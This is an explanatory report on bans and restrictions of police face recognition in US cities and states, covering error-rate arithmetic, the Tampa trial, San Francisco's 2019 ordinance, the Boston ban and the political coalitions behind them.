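# Face recognition bans in US cities and states, and what they show about political coalitions for AI regulation

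## How police use face recognition and how governments restrict it

Face recognition is software that compares a face in an image with stored faces to find or confirm an identity. Phones use it to recognize their owners, and border agencies use it to check travelers against their passports. Police in the United States use it mainly to identify an unknown person in a photograph. Oregon set the first state limit in 2017, a narrow rule that covered only police body cameras. In 2019, city councils began to ban police use, and more states later passed limits of their own. *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (Laperruque, 2025) counts fifteen states with limits by the end of 2024. Congress had passed none by then.

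Civil libertarians, mostly on the left, such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), pushed for these laws because they see surveillance as a threat to rights. Small-government conservatives, including libertarians, seldom work with them but joined the push because they see surveillance as an excess of state power. Some of the laws have lasted, but legislators amended or repealed others, and police ignored a few. Face recognition was among the first kinds of AI that American lawmakers tried to restrict, so the fate of these laws is early evidence about which alliances can keep AI regulation in place and what happens when a higher level of government wants to override a lower one.

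### From a photograph to a suspect

According to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a study by the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body, the software has three parts. A detector finds the face in a picture and crops it. A feature extractor, which is a neural network trained on photographs of many people, turns the crop into a template, a list of numbers that should be nearly the same for two pictures of one person and clearly different for pictures of two people. A comparator takes two templates and produces a similarity score, often on a scale from 0 to 1. Because lighting, expression and camera noise change from one photograph to the next, two photographs of the same person never match exactly. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system treats two faces as a possible match.

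In an investigative search, police compare a photo of an unknown person with a stored database after the event. The FBI runs such a system for police forces around the country. *Biometric Technology Report* (2024), by the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, describes how a search works. An officer starts with a probe photo, often a frame from a security camera. FBI policy requires police to have obtained the photo lawfully in a criminal investigation. It also bars photos of people exercising First Amendment rights, such as marchers at a protest, unless the photo is pertinent to an authorized police activity. The software compares the probe's template with those in the database and returns the most similar faces as a ranked candidate list. The officer can request two to fifty candidates and gets twenty by default.

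The FBI's system always returns a list of candidates. Britain's National Physical Laboratory uses a different standard for accuracy in this kind of search, under which no candidate should score above the match threshold if the person is not in the database (NPL, 2025). A system that always lists twenty people will include at least nineteen wrong ones.

A trained reviewer then compares the candidates with the probe and picks one, or none. Under FBI policy the pick is an investigative lead, and police must have other evidence before they act on it. Robert Williams is the first person known to have gone to jail in the United States because of a face recognition error. The search in his case covered 49 million photographs and returned 243 candidates, and the examiner at the Michigan State Police chose the ninth (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026, *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups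 Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*). A witness then picked Williams from a photo lineup, and Detroit police wrongly arrested him.

### Why a small error rate still produces wrong faces

Suppose police search a database of 10 million photographs, and the threshold gives a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. That means that when the software compares two different people, it scores them above the threshold once in 100,000 tries. The expected number of wrong faces is the size of the database times the rate:

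10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100

Searching a database of 10 million faces with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 returns about 100 innocent people, plus the culprit if he is in the database and the software finds him. A stricter threshold, with a rate of 1 in a million, still returns about ten innocent people. That rate is realistic for good software. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) reports that modern systems make fewer than one false match in a million on clear photographs and miss under 1 percent of true matches.

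*Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, from NIST, the federal laboratory that tests these algorithms, gives the chance that a search turns up at least one wrong face as 1 − (1 − f)^N, where N is the number of photographs searched and f is the false match rate. With 10 million photographs and a false match rate of 1 in 10 million, about 63 percent of searches would turn up a wrong face. The formula does not apply to some algorithms, which adjust their scores so that errors do not grow with the database and have to be tested directly. The National Academies found that for many algorithms the false match rate is higher for women, for Africans and African Americans, and for East and South Asians, in some cases by ten to a thousand times, although the gaps have been shrinking.

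Vendors and police can truthfully say that the best algorithms of 2023 found the right person 99.9 percent of the time when searching 12 million mugshot identities. But that test used posed photographs of people who were in the database, so it has little bearing on a search that uses a blurred video frame of someone who has never had a mugshot.

Human review is supposed to catch the software's mistakes. The National Academies give the example of a reviewer who wrongly accepts just 1 percent of non-matching faces, about the rate at which the best examiners made highly confident mistakes in a 2017 test. Over fifty candidates, the chance of at least one wrong pick is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 percent. The same calculation gives 91 percent for the 243 candidates in the Williams search. Edakoth and colleagues tested 801 untrained volunteers on pairs of different people whom commercial algorithms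 had matched. The volunteers caught some of the errors, but fewer as the threshold got stricter, because the pairs that pass a strict threshold look the most alike.

A witness is a weak check on a face recognition match because the software chose the suspect for his resemblance to the culprit, and the witness sees the same resemblance. Argueta and colleagues had 104 participants at the University of Notre Dame study a man's face, then showed them lineups in which the software's top wrong match took his place. Participants picked this lookalike 8 to 9 percent of the time when he came from a database of 500 or 5,000 photographs, and 20 percent of the time when he came from one of 24,000. The experiment was small and used only photographs of Black men, to hold demographics constant, but police search databases hundreds or thousands of times larger than 24,000. An Indiana law that took effect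 in 2026 forbids police to hold a lineup for a suspect found through face recognition unless they have other evidence against that person.

### Live face recognition and the Tampa trial

Live face recognition scans people on camera as they pass and alerts police when one of them resembles someone on a watch list. It differs legally and morally from an investigative search because it checks everyone on the street, not just a person seen committing a crime. It can also produce far more false alerts than correct ones, because few passers-by are on the list. Suppose 100,000 people walk by in a day, ten of them on the watch list, and the system recognizes nine of the ten but raises a false alert on one in every thousand others. Police get nine correct alerts and about a hundred false ones, and an officer on the street has minutes to decide whether each is right. *The Probabilistic Foundations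 of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the general rule that the odds that an alert is right equal the hit rate divided by the false alert rate, times the odds that a random passer-by is on the list. The paper shows that, for many kinds of surveillance systems, the last term outweighs the others when targets are rare.

Police in Tampa, Florida, began using face recognition on June 29, 2001, in Ybor City, a busy nightlife district, with a program called FaceIt that the manufacturer supplied free. *Drawing a Blank* (Stanley and Steinhardt, 2002) describes the operators' logs, which the ACLU obtained under Florida's open-records law. On four days in July the system signaled 14 possible matches, all of them false, and two confused a man with a woman. Operators had to zoom in on each face by hand, and on one Friday they captured 457 of an estimated 125,000 visitors. The police stopped using the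 system on August 11, later brought it back and upgraded it, and removed it for good in 2003. Its two years of use produced "zero arrests and zero positive identifications", according to Krause's *Fla. Police Eliminate Controversial Facial-Recognition System*. In staged tests it had recognized about 80 percent of volunteers.

Tampa also produced an early version of the alliance behind the later bans. On July 11, 2001, Dick Armey of Texas, the Republican majority leader in the House of Representatives, issued a joint statement with the ACLU. His *Proliferation of Surveillance Devices Threatens Privacy* (2001) called on all state and local governments to stop using such technology. Democracy Now! reported that Representative Bob Barr of Georgia and a police lobbying group opposed to gun control had taken the same side. The opposition faded quickly after the September 11 attacks two months later,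 according to the Los Angeles Times' *One Last City Is Scanning for Faces in the Crowd*, which cites a Harris poll in which 86 percent of Americans endorsed using face recognition to spot terrorists.

The alliance did not end the Tampa program. The police chief dropped it for lack of arrests, and a spokesman said privacy had nothing to do with the decision. The opponents' victory was fragile, because better software could remove the chief's reason for dropping the program.

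Live face recognition has stayed rare in the United States. In *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, Stanley (2026) knows of no serious attempt by a US city between Tampa's and New Orleans's, though a few small jurisdictions installed cameras. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *Our privacy laws need upgrades to address the spread of facial recognition* lists New York and Ohio as also sending live alerts, but gives no details. Laperruque, writing in January 2025, knew of no documented case of American police scanning crowds.

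### The legal tools, from strictest to loosest

Lawmakers have used seven main tools, and each leaves something uncovered.

| Tool | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Forbids government use outright, with few or no exceptions | Searches by federal agents, and by other police forces unless the text covers them |
| Moratorium | Forbids use for a time, or until lawmakers write rules | What happens afterward; a sunset clause ends the law on a set date unless lawmakers renew it |
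| Warrant rule | Requires a judge to approve a search, on probable cause, before police run it | Whether the candidate list is accurate |
| Serious-crime limit | Allows searches only for listed offenses | Any search within the list, often with no judge involved |
| Notice to defendants | Requires prosecutors to disclose that police used face recognition | Searches that never lead to charges |
| Sole-basis rule | Stops police from arresting on a match alone | How little extra evidence is enough |
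| Surveillance approval ordinance | Makes police get the elected council's approval before buying or using surveillance technology | Whatever the council approves |

The order is only approximate. An ordinance that requires council approval works like a ban if the council opposes face recognition, and a warrant rule with wide exceptions may restrict police very little.

Laperruque, who works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, wants the warrant rule to be the foundation of state law. He argues that it would barely hinder honest investigators, because police mostly search for someone whom a camera caught committing a crime, and the picture itself supplies probable cause. The rule would, however, block an officer who wants the names of everybody at a demonstration. It would not make the searches more accurate. A judge who approves the search of a robbery photo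 checks the reason for searching, but the search still returns a hundred wrong faces.

Notice and sole-basis rules address that second problem. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled in *New Jersey v. Arteaga* that defendants have a right to know about the search, because the choice of algorithm, an edited probe photo or the other names on the list might help to clear them. The sole-basis rule is popular with legislatures and also appears in the federal government's advice to police. Laperruque thinks it is weak, because a match can still be nearly all the evidence. If an officer shows a witness the matched photo and the witness identifies the person, that formally counts as a second piece of evidence. Williams and the ACLU's 2024 settlement with Detroit goes further. Detroit police must corroborate a match before they put anyone in a lineup, must use a different photo from the one the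 software returned, and may not tell the witness about the match.

These restrictions address two complaints: that the software misidentifies people, and that the government should not be watching people with it at all. Members of a coalition can support the same bill while caring about different complaints.

### Where a city's power comes from

The US Constitution does not mention cities, which are legally creations of their states. In *Hunter v. Pittsburgh* (1907), the Supreme Court held that a state may change or withdraw a city's powers, within the limits of the state's own constitution. States differ in how much power they give cities. Some follow Dillon's Rule, under which a city has only the powers that the state has granted expressly or by necessary implication. Others grant home rule, a general authority over local affairs that may have some protection in the state constitution.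 Either kind of grant usually covers running a police department, which is why a city council can forbid its own officers to use face recognition.

A state can take that choice away from a city through preemption, in which a higher government's law overrides a lower one's. A preemption floor sets a minimum, so if a state requires a warrant for every search, a city may still ban searches altogether. A ceiling also forbids cities to be stricter, so a state law permitting searches under certain conditions would override a city's ban. If a statute does not specify whether cities may be stricter, courts have to decide whether the local rule conflicts with it. Virginia shows how completely a state can control local police use of face recognition. According to Sherley's *Consumer Privacy and Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), the legislature in 2021 forbade local police to use the technology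 without authorization by state statute, and a year later it passed a statute granting that authorization.

Congress can override conflicting state laws much as states can override city laws, but it has less freedom. It must act within the powers listed in the Constitution, and it cannot order state officials to run a federal program. States have no authority over federal agencies, so state law may stop a city's police from running face recognition on their body-camera video while federal agents on the same operation run it on theirs, as the Reason Foundation points out. Supporters of city restrictions therefore need both a majority on the city council and enough allies in the state legislature to block a law that limits how strict cities can be.

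### How to tell whether a law lasted

In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Patashnik (2008) studied why some celebrated reforms last after enactment while others fail, and argued that keeping a reform may be harder than passing it. In his account, a reform survives when it changes the politics around it, so that the interests it defeated cannot regroup and new ones gain a stake in keeping it. The IBM Center for The Business of Government cites his example of the 1988 Medicare law, which charged older Americans premiums immediately for benefits they would receive later; they protested, and Congress repealed it. Kelman (2008), who had led one of the reforms in the book, noted in *How to sustain reforms* that most of them lost much of their force. Patashnik studied large public reforms rather than city police rules, but a face recognition ban seems to be the kind of reform that his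 account suggests is hard to keep. Its benefits go to people who will never learn that police would otherwise have searched for them, while its costs fall on police departments, which are organized and deal with the council all year.

The easiest test of a law's durability is whether it remains in force, but a law can also be narrowed without being repealed. California's ban on face recognition with police body cameras expired in January 2023 under its sunset clause, and the legislature did not replace it. Vermont barred police use and later allowed it in investigations of child sexual exploitation, a narrow exception that left most of the ban in place. Virginia's 2022 authorization was a much larger change than Vermont's exception.

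It is harder to tell whether police obey the restrictions. New Orleans had an ordinance against using face recognition for surveillance, but its police received live alerts for two years before the *Washington Post* found out. Where no journalist or activist has asked for the records, a lack of reported violations is poor evidence that police are complying.

The remaining test of a coalition is whether the same groups return to defend a law when a police chief asks for an exception or crime rises. This is better evidence that supporters stayed together than roll calls and sponsor lists, which only show who passed the law. The alliance between Armey and the ACLU faced that test after two months, with the September 11 attacks.

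## 2016 to 2019: The first city bans

The first city bans grew out of a campaign for milder laws, under which city councils could still approve surveillance. On September 21, 2016, the ACLU and sixteen other national organizations began asking cities to pass these surveillance approval ordinances, according to the ACLU of DC's *DC Joins Nationwide Community Control Over Police Surveillance Effort* (2016). Officials in a dozen cities joined the campaign at its launch.

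The ACLU's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance Effort Launches with First Wave of Legislation* lists the campaign's principles. A council should vote before police seek money for a surveillance tool, buy it or use it, and should also vote on tools police already own. It should approve specific tools for specific uses after a public hearing, and police should publish data on their use every year. The national ACLU wrote a model bill, which its state chapters adapted with local groups, so a council member who wanted to act had a draft to start from and activists in town who understood it. The ordinances contain borrowed wording. Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Adding Chapter 9.64 to the Oakland Municipal Code* (2018) calls it essential to have "an informed public debate as early as possible" about surveillance technology, and San Francisco's ordinance used the same words a year later.

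Most of the seventeen partners were civil rights and civil liberties groups, such as the NAACP, the Council on American–Islamic Relations and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. One came from the other side of politics: the Tenth Amendment Center, which urges states and cities to refuse to help with federal programs it considers unconstitutional. The federal government pays for much of the surveillance equipment that local police buy, and the Center argued that local ordinances would weaken federal surveillance. The ACLU, on the left, raised a similar concern after Donald Trump's election in November 2016, when it urged councils to stop police from secretly sharing surveillance data with federal immigration agents.

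The dozen cities at the launch included Hattiesburg, Mississippi, and Pensacola, Florida, as well as Boston, New York and Seattle. By May 2019, ten jurisdictions had an approval law, according to Media Alliance's *San Francisco Approves Oversight of Surveillance Tech* (2019). The ACLU later counted 24, with more than 18 million residents.

Seattle's 2017 surveillance ordinance was among the strongest, but it relied on city staff to understand the tools it covered. Katell, Dailey and colleagues (2019) report in *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* that the officials who carried it out did not regard any of the city's surveillance tools as algorithmic systems, although several used machine learning. The officials considered what data each tool collected but hardly considered how the software might go wrong.

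### The evidence campaigners used

As the campaign spread, three investigations of the face recognition software and police practices of 2016 to 2018 gave activists figures to cite at council hearings.

Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology published *The Perpetual Line-Up* in October 2016, after a year of work and more than 100 requests for police records. Georgetown Law's *Half of All American Adults are in a Police Face Recognition Database* (2016) summarizes the results. More than 117 million American adults were in a database that police could search by face, largely because 26 states allowed searches of driver's license and ID photographs. Most of these people were in a database only because they had gotten a license, and a search could wrongly return any of them as a candidate. Of the 52 agencies that acknowledged using face recognition, one had obtained a legislature's approval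 and one could show that it audited its officers' searches. None required a warrant.

The Georgetown researchers thought police use of face recognition was inevitable and wanted legislatures to regulate it rather than ban it, for example by requiring a court order and probable cause to search license photographs. Senator Al Franken, a Minnesota Democrat, and Representative Jason Chaffetz, a Utah Republican who chaired the House Oversight Committee, supported the study. Both called the technology useful for catching criminals and asked for oversight.

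In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested how accurately three commercial programs labeled faces as male or female, comparing results by skin type and sex together. They used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist classified each person's skin type on a six-point scale. The highest error rate among the programs was 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women and 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. The portraits were posed and steadily lit, so poor photographs cannot explain the gap.

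The 34.7 percent figure was an error rate for guessing the sex of darker-skinned women from their faces, but campaigners often cited it as the rate at which police software misidentified Black women. Matching a face to a stored photograph is a different task, and a program can do badly at one and well at the other. The audit was good evidence that companies had sold products without checking how they worked on darker-skinned women, but weaker evidence about how accurately police software matched faces.

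The ACLU's own test, in July 2018, came closer to what police do. It used Rekognition, a program that Amazon sold to police, to compare every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Facial AI Matched Politicians With Criminals in ACLU Test*, 2018). The program matched 28 members, including Republicans and Democrats, to photographs of other people (Snow, *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, 2018). Six belonged to the Congressional Black Caucus, according to the ACLU's *Amazon Facial Surveillance Technology Falsely Identifies 28 Members of Congress with Mugshots* (2018), which called for a moratorium on government use.

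Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong setting. The test ran on the program's default threshold, while Amazon advised police to set it at 95 percent, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test*. Amazon had a point, since a stricter threshold would have removed some or all of the false matches. But a police force could still buy the program, leave the default in place and get results that Amazon itself considered unreliable.

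The test is easier to judge with the arithmetic for searches. Comparing 535 members with 25,000 photographs takes about 13.4 million comparisons. If each of the 28 members drew one wrong match, the false match rate was

28 / 13,375,000 ≈ 1 in 480,000

That is a small rate, yet the program wrongly matched about one member in twenty to someone else. At the same rate, a search of 10 million photographs would return about 21 wrong faces. The ACLU's result therefore reflects the size of police databases as much as the quality of Amazon's program in 2018.

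NIST found that search accuracy improved twentyfold between 2014 and 2018, according to *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025). *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) cites a later NIST report that still found large differences between demographic groups. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025) notes that some vendors never submit their software to NIST and that NIST does not test cloud services. Amazon sold Rekognition as a cloud service.

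Better software addresses the objection about errors but not the objection to being watched, which it may strengthen because accurate software is better at tracking people. Katell and colleagues asked activists whether the benefits of a perfectly accurate system would outweigh the harm of constant observation. San Francisco's supervisors included both objections in their ordinance.

### San Francisco's ordinance

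Aaron Peskin, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors (the city council), introduced the ordinance in January 2019. It was an approval ordinance based on the ACLU's model, and one subsection of the 22-page text banned face recognition.

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 107-19* (2019) requires city departments to get approval for surveillance tools. A department must first write a report on the tool's costs and likely effect on civil liberties. The city's technology committee then drafts a policy for the tool and holds a public hearing, and the supervisors vote on the policy. Departments had 60 days to list the equipment they already owned and 180 days to propose policies for it. The city's auditor checks compliance every year.

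The ordinance offers no such process for face recognition, which it defines as any automated or partly automated process that helps identify or verify a person from the face. Departments may not "obtain, retain, access, or use" it. The same prohibition covers information obtained from face recognition, so under the 2019 wording San Francisco police could not avoid the ban by asking another police force to run a search. They could receive a match they had not requested, as long as they logged it in an annual report. The supervisors justified the ban by finding that the danger to civil rights "substantially outweighs its purported benefits" and that face recognition would worsen racial injustice and threaten people's ability to live free of continuous government monitoring.

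San Francisco's ban applied only to city departments, so federal agents, private companies and residents could still use face recognition. It exempted federally regulated facilities at the airport and the port. It also exempted the district attorney and the sheriff in their investigations, provided they certified in writing that they needed a specific tool and either explained how the ordinance would obstruct their work or stated that giving the explanation would obstruct it. This last exemption reflects a limit on the city's power, because San Francisco is also a county and California law does not let a county board obstruct those two officials' investigations.

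The ordinance does not make clear whether the ban applies in emergencies. When someone faces imminent death or serious injury, a department may use unapproved surveillance technology for up to seven days "without following the provisions of this Chapter", but the ban applies "notwithstanding the provisions of this Chapter".

Anyone could sue the city for a court order to stop a violation and recover legal fees if they won. They first had to give the city written notice and 30 days to correct the violation. The ordinance did not provide for money damages, so people had little reason to sue over a single past search.

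#### Who supported and opposed it

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Rules Committee Meeting Minutes* (2019) list speakers from the ACLU, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Council on American–Islamic Relations, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and the public defender's office. In all, 25 local and national privacy, racial justice and civil rights groups backed the ordinance, according to the ACLU of Northern California. Fewer organizations opposed it, but the minutes for May 6 list twelve speakers against the ordinance, one of them from an anti-crime group, and nine for it. The committee approved it 3 to 0.

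An official from the city's Department of Human Resources had also spoken against the ordinance in April. On May 14, before the first full vote, the supervisors added a clause letting departments use surveillance technology for internal investigations of city employees, which probably met her department's concern. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Board of Supervisors Meeting Minutes* (2019) list other concessions made that day. Departments got 180 days instead of 120 to propose policies for equipment they already had, and could keep using it while the supervisors considered those policies. The ACLU's principles had ruled out favorable treatment for existing equipment, but police and transit managers already had cameras running all over the city.

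The supervisors passed the ordinance that day by 8 to 1, with Catherine Stefani voting against and two members absent. sf.citi's *Surveillance Legislation* (2019), a memo from a trade group for the city's technology companies to its members, summarizes the debate. Stefani asked whether police officers would have to leave the streets to do the paperwork, and a police commander answered that the work would take two to four employees over the next year or so. A transit official warned that bus drivers and riders would be at risk if the supervisors rejected the agency's policies. Peskin replied that the law was meant only to make sure the public was comfortable with how departments used surveillance, not to limit it.

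The memo's summary of the debate does not mention face recognition, probably because the ban changed little for the police. The department said it had stopped testing face recognition in 2017, but it used cameras and other equipment every day, so its managers argued about the part of the ordinance that would change their work. The ban passed easily partly because nobody at city hall had a working face recognition system to defend.

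The full board passed the ordinance 10 to 1 on May 21, with Stefani again casting the only no vote. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors recorded that Peskin had a duplicate of the ordinance made that day to correct a detail. The corrected version passed its final vote on June 4, also 10 to 1, and became law without Mayor London Breed's signature.

#### The phone amendment

The ban turned out to be wider than its sponsor needed. The ordinance barred city departments from even retaining face recognition software. Taken literally, that outlawed many of the phones issued to city employees, because they could unlock by recognizing their owners' faces.

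Peskin sponsored the fix, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019). It lets a department keep a device with built-in face recognition if the manufacturer installed the feature, the department needs the device for other work and did not acquire it for the face recognition, and the feature cannot be deleted. The ordinance does not mention phones by name, but it lets employees keep them. Employees still may not use the face recognition, even to unlock a phone. To buy a new device with the feature, the city must put in writing that no version without it is available. The supervisors passed the amendment 11 to 0 on December 10 and again on December 17, with Stefani in favor.

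The amendment also barred lawsuits over violations that the city had corrected within 30 days of receiving notice. It reworded the ban to cover face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". The new wording suited an amendment about phones, but police could argue that it left searches on another agency's computer outside the ban. In a 2024 ballot measure, voters loosened the approval rules that accompany the ban for police use of surveillance technology.

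### Somerville, Oakland and Berkeley

Three more cities passed bans within five months of San Francisco's first vote.

| City | Council vote in 2019 | Result | Form of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | May 14 (first), June 4 (final) | 8–1, then 10–1 | One clause in a new approval ordinance |
| Somerville, Massachusetts | June 27 | 11–0 | A separate ordinance |
| Oakland, California | July 16 (first) | Unanimous | Addition to its 2018 approval ordinance |
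| Berkeley, California | October 15 | Unanimous | Addition to its 2018 approval ordinance |

Somerville, a city of about 80,000 next to Boston, adopted San Francisco's central ban on obtaining, retaining, accessing or using face recognition or information from it. The sponsor, Ben Ewen-Campen, left out San Francisco's approval process for surveillance technology and put the ban in a separate ordinance. That gave other councils a short text they could pass without first setting up a system to review cameras and license plate readers.

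Oakland and Berkeley already had approval ordinances, so their councils only had to add a rule that no department could ask to use face recognition. Rebecca Kaplan sponsored Oakland's ban and Kate Harrison sponsored Berkeley's. Both cities added "request" to San Francisco's list of forbidden acts, which made it clearer that officers could not ask someone else to run a search. Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission, a standing body of residents that reviews surveillance proposals, supported the city's proposal. Its chair, Brian Hofer, had also spoken in favor of San Francisco's ordinance, so the same few people could carry experience from one Bay Area council to the next.

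Stefani cast the only vote against any of the four bans, and she was a Democrat, like the other ten San Francisco supervisors. Trump had won less than a tenth of San Francisco's vote in 2016, and the other three cities were about as Democratic. Small-government conservatives had no votes on these councils, and the sponsors did not need their support. The Tenth Amendment Center (2019) reported San Francisco's ordinance with approval, but its approval required no concessions from the sponsors and changed no votes.

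Because these bans passed so easily, they are poor evidence about cross-party coalitions. A sponsor in a one-party city can write a stricter law without bargaining with a second party, but then has few allies in the other party if the state legislature considers overruling it. Massachusetts and California were unlikely to overrule their liberal cities in 2019, so the sponsors of the first four bans did not need those allies.

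Companies resisted the bans less than might be expected. *Responsible Facial Recognition and Beyond* (2019) describes Microsoft calling for government regulation of face recognition. It also reports that the ethics board of Axon, a leading maker of police body cameras, advised against using the technology on the cameras until it was more accurate and worked equally well across races and sexes. Both positions left room for sales once the software improved, so they conflicted with a permanent ban but did not obstruct a ban in 2019.

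### The House hearings of 2019

On May 22, 2019, eight days after San Francisco's first vote, the House Committee on Oversight and Reform held a hearing on face recognition. Unlike in the cities, passing a law in Congress required support from both parties, because Democrats controlled the House and Republicans held the Senate and the White House. The committee heard from Joy Buolamwini of *Gender Shades*, Clare Garvie of *The Perpetual Line-Up* and Neema Singh Guliani of the ACLU, so its evidence was much the same as the city councils'.

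Elijah Cummings, the Maryland Democrat who chaired the committee, represented much of Baltimore, where police had used face recognition to identify people at protests over the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man fatally injured in police custody in 2015. Jim Jordan of Ohio, the committee's senior Republican and a firm defender of Trump, objected that the FBI had arranged to search states' driver's license photos without the approval of elected lawmakers, and he called for a time-out on the technology. At a second hearing, on June 4, a witness from the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, said the FBI could search more than 641 million photos.

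Cummings and Jordan had reached the same conclusion, Cummings because he worried about police watching Black protesters and Jordan because he worried about a federal agency acting without permission. A pause would have satisfied both, but a permanent law would have had to settle two questions they had not discussed in any detail: whether to forbid searches or require a warrant, and whether to bind local police as well as the FBI. Congress could have met Jordan's objection by voting to authorize the searches, but that would not have satisfied someone who opposed them altogether.

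The effort then lost what momentum it had. The House opened its impeachment inquiry into Trump in September, with the Oversight Committee among the investigating committees and Jordan leading much of the president's defense. Cummings died on October 17. His successor, Carolyn Maloney of New York, held a third hearing in January 2020 and promised a bill. The committee was also poorly placed to write one because, although it could question the FBI, the Judiciary Committee handles most legislation on warrants and criminal procedure.

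The bipartisan bills introduced in the Senate in 2019 were much narrower than a pause. The Commercial Facial Recognition Privacy Act, introduced in March, would have regulated companies but not the police. In November, Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, proposed requiring federal agents to get a warrant before using face recognition to follow a person for more than 72 hours. This requirement would not have covered ordinary investigative searches, the use that the Georgetown study had documented. Neither bill became law.

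## 2020 to early 2021: Bans spread after the George Floyd protests

On May 25, 2020, a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and protests against police violence spread across the country. By June 2021, while the bills in Congress stalled, four more cities and the first county had followed San Francisco and Somerville in banning face recognition.

| Place | Date | Vote | Whom the ban covers |
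|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | June 24, 2020 | 13–0 | City government and its contractors |
| Portland, Maine | August and November 3, 2020 | Council vote, then a ballot measure | City government |
| Portland, Oregon | September 9, 2020 | Unanimous | City government and, from January 2021, businesses open to the public |
| Minneapolis | February 12, 2021 | 13–0 | City government |
| King County, Washington | June 1, 2021 | Unanimous | County government, including the sheriff |

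New Orleans also restricted face recognition in December 2020, in an ordinance that its council later loosened.

### Boston

Councilors Michelle Wu and Ricardo Arroyo introduced Boston's ban on May 6, nearly three weeks before Floyd's death. WBZ NewsRadio's *Boston To Ban Face Surveillance Technology* traces the issue in Massachusetts to a campaign the state's ACLU affiliate began in the summer of 2019. Somerville, Brookline, Northampton, Cambridge and Springfield already had bans. The protests added urgency and a new argument, as Arroyo warned that police could use face recognition to monitor marchers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, credited both the ACLU affiliate and the "Black-led movement against racism and police brutality".

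*Overwhelming Support For Banning Face Surveillance In Boston*, from the ACLU of Massachusetts's Privacy SOS, describes the four-hour hearing on June 9. The Boston Teachers Union, the Muslim Justice League, an immigrant students' group, MIT researchers and more than 50 residents spoke for the ban, and nobody spoke against it. Joy Buolamwini, whose *Gender Shades* audit had given earlier campaigns evidence, also testified. The sponsors did not need the support of conservative groups, and none appear among the supporters.

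The police commissioner, William Gross, told the council that his department did not use face recognition because it was unreliable. He said the software could misidentify him too, as an African American, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Boston Lawmakers Vote To Ban Use Of Facial Recognition Technology* (2020). He objected only to its errors and said the department would not use it unless it was "100 percent accurate", so a more accurate program could in principle have changed his mind.

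The police department used BriefCam, a program that searches and summarizes video, and the newest version included face recognition. At a working session on June 19, police representatives said their license let them switch that feature off, and they asked for wording that would let them keep the rest of the program. The ban was useful even though the city did not have face recognition, because police might otherwise have acquired it in a routine software upgrade.

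The ordinance shows how closely cities copied one another's laws. San Francisco's departments could not "obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition, and Boston's list added "possess". Boston City Council's *Report of Committee Chair* (2020) records that EFF, a national organization, helped Arroyo propose changes to the draft. The City of Boston's earlier draft (2020) let police use face recognition evidence about a specific crime no matter who produced it, so a detective could have asked the state police to run a search. The most important change was to exclude evidence generated "by or at the request of Boston or any Boston official". Police may still use a match that another agency sends them without being asked.

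Another amendment seems to have narrowed the ban when the committee meant to extend it. The committee's report describes the amendment as extending the ban to private surveillance under a city permit, but the earlier draft already forbade the city to issue permits authorizing any third party to use face recognition. The amended text forbids such permits only where the third party acts "on behalf of Boston", so it does not cover permits for a company scanning faces for its own purposes.

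Anyone may sue for a court order against a violation, and the city must pay the legal fees of plaintiffs who win, but the ordinance does not provide for damages. City employees who violate the ban may face retraining, suspension or dismissal. No city body may accept evidence obtained in violation of the ban, but this rule does not bind the state courts that try criminal cases.

On the morning of the vote, national news outlets reported that Detroit police had wrongly jailed Robert Williams, and the ACLU of Michigan filed a complaint on his behalf. Wu cited the arrest in the council meeting as proof that the problem "is one that is real", according to Daily Dot. The news came too late to affect the outcome in Boston, where no one had testified against the ban and all 13 councilors voted for it. It mattered more to the campaign elsewhere, because activists who had relied on error rates could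 now name a man the software had helped put in jail.

#### What happened next in Boston

In 2021 Arroyo and Wu sponsored a second law, which requires approval for surveillance tools such as license plate readers and social media monitoring. *Councillor Culpepper raises alarm over new police surveillance tools* (Miller, 2026) reports that police acquired social media monitoring software without approval three years in a row. They also kept using two programs after the council voted against them in July 2025. Wu has been mayor since November 2021, so the police force bypassing the ordinance is part of her administration.

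Police Commissioner Michael Cox defended the purchases at a hearing on November 10, 2026, by citing a clause that allows police to skip approval in "exigent circumstances". *Councilors, community activists grill police, city on surveillance technology* (Miller, 2026) reports that officials counted the annual Caribbean Carnival as such a circumstance. The face recognition ban has no such clause, so police have less room to reinterpret it. But it also requires no reports, which makes violations harder to discover.

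Boston's alliance has outlasted the protests that strengthened it. The ACLU affiliate and the Muslim Justice League, which had both backed the 2020 ban, criticized the police again in 2026. All but one councilor signed on to an amendment that would require police to notify the council within 30 days of deploying a tool under the emergency clause, according to Miller (2026), in *Councillors to push for tougher rule on police use of surveillance tech*. The council is still nearly unanimous, but it has had trouble getting the police to obey.

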